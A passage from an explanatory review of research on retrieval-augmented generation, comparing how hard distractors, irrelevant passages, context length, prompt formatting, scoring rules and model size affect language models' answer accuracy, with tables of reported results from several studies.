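A score of 14.6% is very low for a model that only has to copy an answer from one passage. The researchers read the outputs and found that 73.6% were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". One question asked how many people were on death row in the United States, and the passage gave the number as 2,718. The model wrote underscores and then "Please extract". Of the outputs with placeholders, 98.5% were wrong, so they account for about 85% of the model's errors. Llama 3 was apparently continuing the prompt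 as if it were a worksheet. It did this less often when the prompt also contained random passages, and its score rose because it gave actual answers more often. The researchers don't explain why the extra text had this effect.

One likely cause of the placeholders is the lack of a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat models are trained with these markers, but the original experiment gave them plain text. Mazuryk and colleagues added the template, then raised the limit from 15 to 100 tokens, and finally replaced the instruction. The new instruction was to extract the answer from one of the documents, and it removed the five-token limit and the option of replying "NO-RES". The table shows the effect of each step.

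| Settings | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit, 16-bit | 14.6% | 67.9% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| With chat template | 67.5% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
| With template and 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% | 54.7% | 68.9% |
| With template, 100 tokens and plainer instruction | 87.0% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 78.9% |

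The template alone turned Llama 3's gain into a large loss. The model now tended to write full sentences, for which 15 tokens were often too few. Asked who was running for lieutenant governor in Georgia, it used up the limit in one output on "The answer can be found in Document", followed by the document's number and part of its title. With fourteen random passages, such cut-off answers made up 74% of Llama 3's errors. Formatting mostly explains both the large gain in the first row and the large loss in the second, so the scores alone don't show how much random passages help or harm Llama 3.

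Under the plainer instruction, all five models scored between 81% and 87% with the gold passage alone, and adding fourteen random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. So the original benefit came largely from settings that were especially bad for short prompts.

### What the reproduction leaves open

Random passages still helped in some settings. With the template and 100 tokens but the original instruction, Llama 2 gained 14 points from fourteen random passages. About half of its wrong answers with the gold passage alone contained "NO-RES", so the option to decline may explain much of the gain. Qwen 2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4% under another instruction, which asked for a short answer and let the model say it was unsure. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) also reported that some kinds of noise, including strings of words that don't form a proper sentence, raised the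 accuracy of several models. It isn't clear whether those gains would remain after a similar change of settings.

It is also unclear whether 4-bit storage caused the benefit. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that it did not, and their figures for MPT support this, since that model gained just as much at 16 bits. But Llama 2 did not gain at 16 bits. In one run, its score fell from 60.9% with the gold passage alone to 53.6% with fourteen random passages. In another, with different software but supposedly equivalent settings, it stayed at 61.0%.

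More importantly, the researchers did not try the revised settings on hard distractors or on search results with random passages added, the experiment behind the 35% figure. They reproduced the harm from hard distractors only under the original settings, so their study gives no reason to think that the harm was an artefact of those settings. Amiraz and colleagues found a similar but smaller harm in newer readers. The size of the harm seems to depend on the test. When Leto and colleagues added passages from just below the top five search results, Mistral's score fell by less than one point, perhaps because it already had five gold passages.

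The plainer instruction also has a drawback, since it doesn't let the reader decline to answer. That suits a test in which the gold passage is always present, but in a working system it would instruct the reader to extract an answer even when the search had found none.

### Right answers that count as wrong

Some of the errors in these experiments are not clearly errors. One question was who the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after. The listed answer was "Emily D. West", and the gold passage mentioned that she was also known as Emily Morgan. A model replied "Emily Morgan", then added "NO-RES". A program that looks for the listed name marks this as wrong, though a person would probably accept the name and be puzzled by the "NO-RES".

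Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much scoring matters in tests without retrieval. They gave seven models the same questions with twelve differently worded prompts. On school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers by their meaning, the standard deviation was half a point. Automatic scoring worked well on mathematics problems, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions.

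This result doesn't transfer directly to RAG, because the science test scored the probabilities of the answer options, whereas Cuconasu and colleagues searched the output for a string. The wording still made some real difference, since human judges gave the same verdict on all twelve answers for only 73% of questions. Llama 3's underscores also contained no answer for a human judge to find.

### Obeying an instruction or being distracted

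Accuracy also counts an abstention as a failure, even when the reader was following its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with an instruction to answer only from the context provided or else reply "Not enough information". When the context was three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. It had followed the instruction each time, but its accuracy was 0%, the same score it would have received if the passages had distracted it in every run.

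The model could evidently answer most of the questions without passages, scoring 83.7%, compared with 77.6% with ordinary search results. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without passages, but replied "Not enough information" with search results. This comparison is less reliable because the prompt without passages included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge. The 147 runs also cover only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects.

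Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, ran a larger experiment that separates abstention from error. They selected trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer without help, then added a single passage. They tested both the base model and the version trained further to follow instructions.

| Version and passage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
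| Basic, random passage | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Basic, hard distractor | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Instruction-trained, random passage | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Instruction-trained, hard distractor | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |

The random passage lowered the instruction-trained version's accuracy more than the hard distractor did, but the hard distractor led to about forty times as many wrong answers. The accuracy comparison mainly measures how readily the model abstains, while the number of wrong answers is much closer to what most people mean by being misled.

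Yeh and Li argue that outputs alone can't show why an answer changed, so they also compared the model's internal state just before it answered, with and without the passage. In the instruction-trained version, random passages shifted this state substantially, and the larger the shift, the more likely the model was to abstain. The shift was mostly absent in the basic version. Instruction training therefore seems to strengthen a response to useless text that is distinct from confusion.

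Noise can make the same model both abstain more and give more wrong answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. On questions that the model should have been able to answer from memory, abstentions rose from 0% to 35.5% and wrong answers rose from 21.7% to 50.0%, so the passages did substantial harm even if abstentions are not counted as errors.

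Small changes in an instruction can shift the balance between wrong answers and abstentions. In one test from *PrismRAG* (2025), the basic prompt already allowed the reader to say "I don't know". Rewriting the reasoning steps to make the reader check each document and to stress this option raised abstentions from 11.7% to 21.4%. Wrong answers fell by 2.9 points, but right answers fell by 6.7. With the same steps but without the emphasis, the abstention rate was 12.1%.

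An instruction can also produce wrong answers directly. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models passages about news events and changed only the instruction. The first version let the model weigh the passage against what it knew. The second told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. For events that the models could have learned about in training, the second version made them repeat a false passage far more often, from 33.9% to 87.0% of the time for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1, two OpenAI models from 2025. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

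Both effects could occur on the same question. One question asked which caucus two members of the US Congress had tried to form in 2021. Under the first instruction, o4-mini gave the right name, the America First Caucus, whether the passage was true or false. Under the second, it abstained when the passage was true and repeated the passage's wrong name when it was false.

The instruction that included a check also gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. Lai and Huang separated these two parts in a further test on more recent events. Giving the passage priority made models repeat false answers more often, and adding the check made them do so less often. In this test, the combined instruction made only o4-mini repeat false answers more often, probably because models had few right answers of their own to abandon.

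### What a fair test must hold fixed

To show that a hard distractor misleads a reader, a test should change only that passage. In the Lincoln example, the Kentucky passage would stay next to the question, and the Robert passage would replace an equally long piece of the paragraph about airbag patents. The reader, its numerical precision, the chat template, the instruction and the token limit would stay the same.

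Keeping settings constant is necessary for a fair comparison, but it is not enough. Cuconasu and colleagues used the same instruction and token limit throughout, yet these affected short and long prompts differently. Researchers also need to read the outputs for each condition, starting with the gold passage alone, and fix any placeholders or cut-off answers before comparing scores. Repeating the test with a second instruction would show whether the result depends on the wording.

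Scoring should separate right answers, wrong answers taken from the added passage, other wrong answers and abstentions, as Lai and Huang do. They also match the lengths of their passages and first ask each question without a passage to find out what the model already knows. But their false passages state a wrong answer outright, so their test measures trust in a document more than confusion between similar subjects. Hard distractors would need to be tested the same way, once with the gold passage in the prompt and once without it, because abstaining is a mistake in the first case and correct in the second. Mazuryk and colleagues have published their code, so running hard distractors through their revised settings would be an easy first step.

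## Does resemblance to the question do the harm, or the length of the text?

When a retriever returns ten passages instead of five, the language model gets twice as much text, and most of the extra text resembles the question without answering it. If the model then makes more mistakes, either the added length or the resemblance could be the cause. If it is length, a developer can cut any text the answer doesn't need, starting with what is obviously irrelevant. That would help little if resemblance is the cause, and the developer would instead have to remove the passages that look most relevant but don't answer the question.

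A useful test of whether resemblance or length does the harm keeps the answer in the prompt and changes either the length or the kind of text around it. Simply cutting the text may remove the answer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) showed this with BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts, such as who went to which room, through the text of books. When Arjmandi removed three quarters of each prompt from the middle, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92% to 31%, because the facts remained in fewer than 1% of the prompts. When the same amount of text was removed but the facts were kept, the score went from 93% to 95%.

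### Distractors and random documents of equal length

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with whole documents in *MUDDLE*. They used 270 questions about 85 long documents and gave models the right document alone or with two or four others. The hard distractors (a term used in its broad sense from here on) were documents on the same topic, which they checked for leaked answers. The random documents were hard distractors chosen for other questions, so they came from the same pool and had similar numbers of pages.

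| Added documents | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| 2 hard distractors | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| 4 hard distractors | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Two hard distractors lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random documents did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random documents did. These gaps amount to about eight and eleven questions. The p-value for both comparisons combined is 0.016, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the type of document made no difference. The other two models show no consistent pattern. Gemini did slightly better with four hard distractors than with four random documents, and Grok did slightly better with two hard distractors than with two random documents. Luo and colleagues ran each condition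 only once, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

The lengths also don't match exactly. With two added documents, the typical prompt with hard distractors had 11% more characters than its random counterpart, and with four it had 6% more. This probably explains little of the gap. Going from two random documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra length of the hard distractors would lower the score by half a point at most. The kind of mistake the distractors caused is a bigger uncertainty. Models were instructed to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lacked the answer, and that reply was scored as wrong, so some of the loss may come from models declining to answer.

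*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with much shorter texts and two small language models. Each prompt had twenty 50-word excerpts, one of which contained the answer. In one version, the other nineteen were BM25's top results. In the other version, excerpts from far down the BM25 ranking replaced fifteen of those nineteen.

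| Reader | Gold excerpt only | With 19 hard distractors | With 4 hard distractors and 15 low-ranked excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The figures are the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. Since the length hardly changed, the improvement must come from weaker competition from the distractors. But the swap recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and less of Qwen's. Qwen's gain in exact matches could be chance, although it clearly improved on more lenient measures. With 80-word excerpts, its gain in exact matches disappeared. The unrecovered loss could come from the length of the text or from the four hard distractors that remained.

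*Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five bands by the similarity of their embeddings, and the models' accuracy fell as similarity rose. The models also wrote longer chains of reasoning when distractors were more similar to the question, but not when the distractors were longer. The bands mix random documents, old chats and hard distractors, so they may differ in more than similarity.

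### Length with nothing to distract the reader

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that length itself does harm, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then put filler between the two. The problems included simple sums, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and programming.

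To check whether the models couldn't find the evidence, the researchers separately asked them to recite the evidence and the question word for word. When unrelated essays extended the multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy on them still fell by 24.2%.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one problem, x1 was 100, x2 equaled x1 and x3 was x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly gave x2 as 100, then answered that x3 couldn't be worked out because x2 was unknown. Finally, the researchers masked the filler, so that the model couldn't attend to it but the evidence stayed as far from the question as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost between 20 and 50 percentage points depending on the task, and Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 34.

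A model can't attend to masked filler, so it can't confuse the filler with the evidence, and resemblance can't explain these losses. But the losses may not show what ordinary text of the same length would do. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, of a kind models never encounter in training. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with the filler visible, but only 48% to 54% with it masked.

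Spaces are not neutral either. On the multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was spaces. Masking and spaces, which Du and colleagues used to remove distraction, therefore both probably exaggerate the harm from length. However, Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens on these questions, so longer text might still impair reasoning.

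Du and colleagues found smaller losses in most of the commercial models they tested. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, but this figure needs checking, because the same table lists identical results for Claude on two other tasks.

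Arjmandi's experiment with BABILong gives a more natural estimate because the text around the facts is ordinary prose. Removing three quarters of the prompt while keeping every fact raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. On another test, which asks models to trace connections through a long list of links, the same treatment did not significantly improve any of the four models' scores. Unrelated text thus lowers some models' scores by several points on some tasks, even when little of it resembles the question.

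### Text that gives a rival answer

Liu also filled the prompt with sentences in the same form as the answer, such as ones giving the secret codes of other things. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B was then right only 11% to 21% of the time, compared with nearly 100% with neutral filler. The details of the experiment change the meaning of this result, which looks like very strong evidence that resemblance does the harm.

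Liu's program drew the subjects of these sentences at random from 51 nouns, so some prompts contained a second sentence about the river with a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when no other sentence was about the river, but only 25% to 52% of the time when at least one was. Sentences that shared the wording but were about something else therefore did almost no harm at this length. The damage came from prompts that gave two codes for one river, which left the question with no single right answer. Every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more contained such a contradiction, and those of 32,000 tokens contained about fifty on average.

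The result is better evidence about contradictory passages than about hard distractors. It is still relevant to people who share a name, because passages about two different Judge Days contradict each other in the same way once the passage titles are removed.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern while keeping the number of distractors at fifty. Accuracy was 100% when none of them was easily confused with the answer, 67% with one such decoy and 33% with two. With five to 35 decoys, it stayed between 7% and 13%. Distractors that contained a numeric code with a different label, such as "backup code", did no harm. The samples were small (fifteen attempts with fifty decoys), so only the general shape of the curve is reliable.

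### Distractors do more harm in longer texts

Length and resemblance can also reinforce each other. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models by hiding a sentence in essays or research papers of eight lengths. Chroma develops a database for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in finding that shorter prompts work better, but it published its code.

One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the hidden answer was to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors: the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the college classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice the author had once thought was the best but no longer did. A careful reader can tell all four from the answer, unlike Liu's contradictory codes.

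A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. The same distractors did more harm as the surrounding text became longer. When they failed, Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. This part of the study used only one hidden sentence for each of its two topics, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

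Neither resemblance to the question nor length explains another of Chroma's results. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which left its length and topic unchanged. Chroma offers no firm explanation, but the result means that texts of equal length and similar content can still distract models to different degrees.

### How hard distractors take attention from the right passage

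In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100%. Their main finding was that the first few hard distractors caused most of the harm. They attribute this to how an attention head divides its weight among the tokens in a prompt.

The head computes a score for every token. A token's weight is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose that the prompt contains these parts:

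- The gold passage has G tokens, each with the score s.
- The distractors have D tokens in total. A share p of them belongs to hard distractors and the rest to weaker ones, such as filler.
- Each token in a hard distractor scores Δh less than s, and each token in a weaker one scores Δe less. Hard distractors resemble what the head is looking for, so Δh is smaller than Δe.
- The question and instructions have O tokens, each scoring Δo less than s.

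The share of attention that goes to the gold passage is then

G e^s / (G e^s + (1 − p) D e^(s − Δe) + p D e^(s − Δh) + O e^(s − Δo))

Dividing the top and bottom by G e^s gives

attention on the gold passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

with a = (D/G) e^(−Δe), b = (D/G) e^(−Δh) and c = (O/G) e^(−Δo). Here a is the weight of the distractors relative to the gold passage if all of them are weak, b is their relative weight if all of them are hard, and c is the relative weight of everything else.

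Gao and colleagues write a and b with D in place of D/G, which makes both too large by a factor of the gold passage's length. This doesn't affect their argument about the shape of the curve. In a long text, a and b are much larger than 1 + c, so the shape depends only on b/a, from which D/G cancels. D/G does affect the curve's height, since a gold passage surrounded by more text gets less attention.

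The curve is steep at first because each hard distractor that replaces a weak one adds the same amount to the denominator. Adding 5 to a denominator of 2 shrinks the fraction much more than adding 5 to a denominator of 50.

If a = 1, b = 54.6 and c = 0, the gap between Δe and Δh is 4, because e⁴ is 54.6. If the distractors are also 1,000 times as long as the gold passage, Δe is 6.9 and Δh is 2.9. This example is fairly realistic, since Gao and colleagues measured a Δe of about 7 to 10 and a Δh of about 2 to 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the example next to that model's measured accuracy on questions typed into Google. The prompts were 128,000 tokens long and mixed hard distractors with a few repeated sentences about grass, sky and sun.

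| Share of hard distractors | Attention on gold passage (illustration) | Accuracy (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.39 | 85.5% |
| 5% | 0.21 | 76.0% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 70.5% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 66.0% |
| 100% | 0.02 | 62.0% |

About three quarters of the loss in attention occurs in the first tenth of the range. In the same tenth, accuracy falls by 14.5 of the 25 points it loses in total, or 58%, whereas a steady decline would give 10%. On the same questions, 63% of Qwen2.5 7B's total loss occurred in the first tenth.

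Accuracy doesn't simply follow attention, though. In the illustration, attention on the gold passage almost disappears when all the distractors are hard, yet the model still answered 62% of the questions correctly. A 1% share of hard distractors cuts attention by about a fifth but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Liu found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which performed well until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then got worse quickly. Both studies measured attention, but neither showed that it causes the errors. When Gao and colleagues sharpened the model's attention, which should have favoured the gold passage, accuracy fell. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it.

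The "first drop" is also about a hundred passages in the longest prompts. The passages had 100 to 150 tokens each, so a prompt of 128,000 tokens held about a thousand, and the drop was a tenth of them. In prompts of 4,000 tokens, where a tenth is about three passages, Llama's accuracy was 89.0% with no hard distractors, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard and 82.5% when all of them were. An ordinary RAG system sends perhaps five to twenty passages, and nearly all of them are similar to the question, so it starts with a share of similar text near the top of the range, though with much less text. The steep early part of the curve matters most to systems that gather hundreds of documents before they answer.

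### Removing distractors from a long prompt

Removing passages changes both the length and the share of hard distractors, so Gao and colleagues ran two versions of a filtering experiment. In both, they started with about 131,000 tokens and removed roughly 20,000 at a time until 27,000 remained. In one version, the text started as 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and they removed the hard distractors. In the other, they reversed the starting proportions and removed the random passages.

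As the text was shortened to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions. Removing hard distractors worked clearly better only at the last step, when they made up 3% of the distractors in one version and 97% in the other. In another experiment, the researchers shortened the text while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy rose along similar curves in all three. They conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from shortening the text, unless the filtering removes almost every hard distractor.

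The paper's main results allow a rough check because they include prompts that differ only in length or only in how much the text resembles the question. The table gives the average gain over the four question sets when the other passages were random.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard distractors cut from 80% to 20%, length kept at 128,000 tokens | +1.1 points | +1.0 points |
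| Length cut from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors kept | +9.1 points | +23.8 points |

These comparisons support the researchers' conclusion but don't fit their explanation well. By the attention formula, replacing three quarters of the hard distractors should raise attention on the gold passage several times over, though from a very low level. Removing random passages should barely change it, since hard distractors take most of the attention. But removing random passages affected accuracy more than replacing hard distractors did.

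One possible reason is that random passages draw more attention than the formula predicts. Gao and colleagues measured the scores only against the repeated filler, and a real paragraph about something else may look more like an answer than filler does. But this can't be the whole reason, because Llama also gained 5.6 points on average when the text removed in the second comparison was filler. Length seems to make it harder to pick out the right passage among hard distractors, an effect that agrees with Chroma's finding but that the formula leaves out.

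### Where the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because studies use texts of different lengths and mean different things by "removing distractors". Gao and colleagues' results on the Google questions show the effects of both length and resemblance to the question. Each prompt contained the gold passage and only one kind of added text.

| Reader | Added text | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
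|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Filler | 89.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random passages | 88.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hard distractors | 82.5% | 75.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Filler | 84.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random passages | 78.5% | 70.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard distractors | 74.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Filler | 93.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
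| Qwen3-Next 80B | Random passages | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Hard distractors | 88.0% | 84.0% | 77.5% |

The 16,000-token column matches the most text that OpenAI's file search tool passes on by default. At that length, hard distractors lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points compared with filler in all three models. Increasing filler from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 9 points but did not lower the accuracy of the other two models. So for prompts of ordinary size, resemblance does more harm than length. Each figure is based on 200 questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but these gaps are larger.

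The rows for hard distractors don't isolate the effect of length, because longer prompts also contain more distractors. From 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama lost 20.5 points with hard distractors, which combines the effects of length and of additional distractors, and 2 points with filler.

This table is consistent with the filtering experiment. Replacing every hard distractor with filler helps a great deal, but replacing only some of them in a very long prompt helps little, because the remaining ones are enough to mislead the model. In that case, shortening the text helps more.

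The same reasoning may explain why Luo and colleagues found such small effects in prompts of several hundred thousand characters. Their questions came with whole documents, often dozens of pages long, and most of the text in the right document is on topic but doesn't answer the question. Even the prompt with no added documents may therefore have been past the point where adding such text does the most harm. They also tested newer models, which could explain the small effects too, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

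Studies disagree about whether neutral text does harm. Liu found that up to 32,000 tokens of it did not lower a small Qwen model's score, while Gao and colleagues found that a larger model from the same series scored 9.5 points lower with 32,000 tokens of filler than with 4,000. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this disagreement. Liu's prompt ended with the exact words that came before the code in the hidden sentence, so the model only had to continue the phrase. The Google questions rarely share so much wording with the passage that answers them. The NoLiMa tests described earlier showed the same contrast between questions that repeat the hidden sentence's words and questions that don't.

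## Do larger models and longer reasoning remove the problem?

In these experiments, hard distractors often reduce accuracy more in small models than in large ones. If errors keep falling as models grow, developers could wait for better models instead of improving the retriever. Models that write out their reasoning before answering might also make fewer errors, because they can check whether a passage is about the right person or date.

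### Early evidence that size helps

Some of the first evidence concerned the word-overlap heuristic, the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had found in BERT. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested BERT and two similar models on pairs of texts that share most of their words. In half of the pairs, relying on the shared words gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. They measured reliance on the heuristic by the gap in accuracy between the two halves:

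HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic helps − accuracy where it misleads

Scores range from 0, for a model that shared words don't affect, to 100, for a model that relies on them alone. The table gives the scores of a smaller and a larger version of each model, after one pass through the training data and after six.

| Task | Model | Passes | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
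| Does one sentence follow from the other? | BERT | 1 | 93.7 | 63.5 |
| | BERT | 6 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 1 | 89.7 | 18.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 6 | 21.2 | 7.2 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | RoBERTa | 1 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 6 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| | ELECTRA | 1 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| | ELECTRA | 6 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| Does the paragraph answer the question? | ELECTRA | 1 | 37.1 | 18.1 |
| | ELECTRA | 6 | 35.9 | 18.8 |

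(The paper prints 4.2 for the larger RoBERTa after six passes on the first task, but the two accuracies it lists, 99.6% and 92.4%, differ by 7.2.)

On the first task, both size and training made a large difference. After one pass of training, the larger RoBERTa scored 71 points lower on HEUR than the smaller one but only 1.9 points higher on the standard test, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown almost none of this improvement. On the second task, size made little difference, and even the best model judged only about 42% of the misleading pairs correctly.

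A low HEUR score can also make a model look better than it is. The score of BERT's smaller version fell from 93.7 to 18.5 partly because its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on examples where the heuristic helps. Averaged over both halves, its accuracy after six passes was 53%, barely better than guessing.

The third task is the closest to what a RAG reader does. In one example, the question asked what vehicle category Chrysler changed to in 1977. The paragraph mentioned Chrysler and described how American car makers shrank their cars around that year, but it didn't contain the answer. After six passes, the larger ELECTRA recognised 72% of such questions as unanswerable, compared with 55% for the smaller one. Size helped, but the larger model still treated more than a quarter of these hard distractors as if they held the answer.

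Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare examples, including the few training examples in which the heuristic fails. They compared how well the models predicted 3,000 unseen sentences and found that the larger versions had only a slight advantage on ordinary sentences but a clear one on unusual sentences. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, and all of these models are tiny by current standards.

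### How entrainment changes with size

For models that write text, the effect of size depends on what the prompt contains. Kukreja and colleagues measured contextual entrainment, the rise in a word's logit after it has appeared in the prompt, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the results with a power law:

E(N) = a × N^b

E is the rise in the logit, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. If b is negative, the effect shrinks as models grow. For false statements b was −0.33, so a model ten times as large should show about 47% of the effect (10^(−0.33)).

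| Context | Rise at 111 million | Rise at 13 billion | Fitted change per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | −53% |
| Related statement | 7.06 | 3.90 | −27% |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +65% |

The influence of irrelevant statements also grew, by about 23% per tenfold increase. The Pythia models, a separate family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same split.

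Kukreja and colleagues explain this by two tendencies that strengthen with size, copying whatever is in the prompt and suppressing text that conflicts with what the model learned in training. A random word doesn't conflict with anything the model learned, so only the copying affects it. They did not look inside the models to check this explanation. If it is right, the sharp fall in the effect of false statements would help little with questions about a firm's private files, which the model never saw in training.

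Related statements are more like hard distractors, and larger models handled them better. In the smallest model, a related statement raised the logit of the distracting word by 5.7 more than that of the correct word. In the largest, the difference was only about 0.6, because the correct word gained almost as much. The effect of random words grows with model size, but this matters less because even in the largest model it multiplies a word's odds by only about seven, which is rarely enough to make it the answer.

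### Whole sentences in twenty models

In their study of whole sentences, Liu and Chu covered newer and larger models, twenty in all, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Entrainment fell as models grew, but what they call distraction rose. They calculate both from the average log-probability per token of a sentence:

change = average with the context in the prompt − average without it

Entrainment is how much more likely the context makes the model to write the context sentence itself, and distraction is the same change for any other sentence. Suppose the context is "Paris is part of France" and the question is which country Tokyo is in. Entrainment is the change for "Paris is part of France", while distraction could be the change for "Tokyo is part of Japan". Making that second sentence more likely would be an improvement, so a rise in distraction, in this sense, needn't mean more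 errors.

The clearest trends with model size come from opinion questions in a survey of people's values. The prompt contained an opinion on one subject, such as having immigrants as neighbours, before a question on another, such as the importance of family. Entrainment fell from 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion, a modest decline for such a large difference in size. These values mean that the context made each of its own tokens about 50 times as likely in the small model and about 28 times as likely in the large one. Over the same range, distraction rose from 0.06 to 0.27 for a statement that answered the question. Liu and Chu think that larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style, which makes similar statements more likely.

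The two studies disagree about how model size affects the pull of false statements. Kukreja and colleagues found that it fell to a quarter as size increased, while Liu and Chu found that it rose slightly. The results may differ because Kukreja and colleagues tracked only the word that gives the false answer, whereas Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence, including words like "is part of". A larger model may also assign a false sentence a lower probability to begin with, which leaves more room for a rise.

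Lower entrainment doesn't reliably mean better answers either. When Liu and Chu switched off the attention heads specific to each kind of fact, entrainment almost disappeared, but accuracy after an unhelpful sentence rose by only 1.4 points. Switching off the shared heads described earlier removed only about half of the entrainment but raised accuracy by 3.8 points. Without context in the prompt, switching off the specific heads lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, compared with 2.3 points for the shared heads. All six models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether switching off heads would work as well in larger ones.

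Results from small models are good evidence that a mechanism exists, and they show how it changes over the range tested, but they can't establish the error rate of a current model. Kukreja and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and Liu and Chu switched off reasoning in the models that had it. Outsiders can't repeat the attention-head experiments on the leading commercial models because the companies keep the parameters private, so the best evidence about those models comes from their answers.

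### Larger readers with real search results

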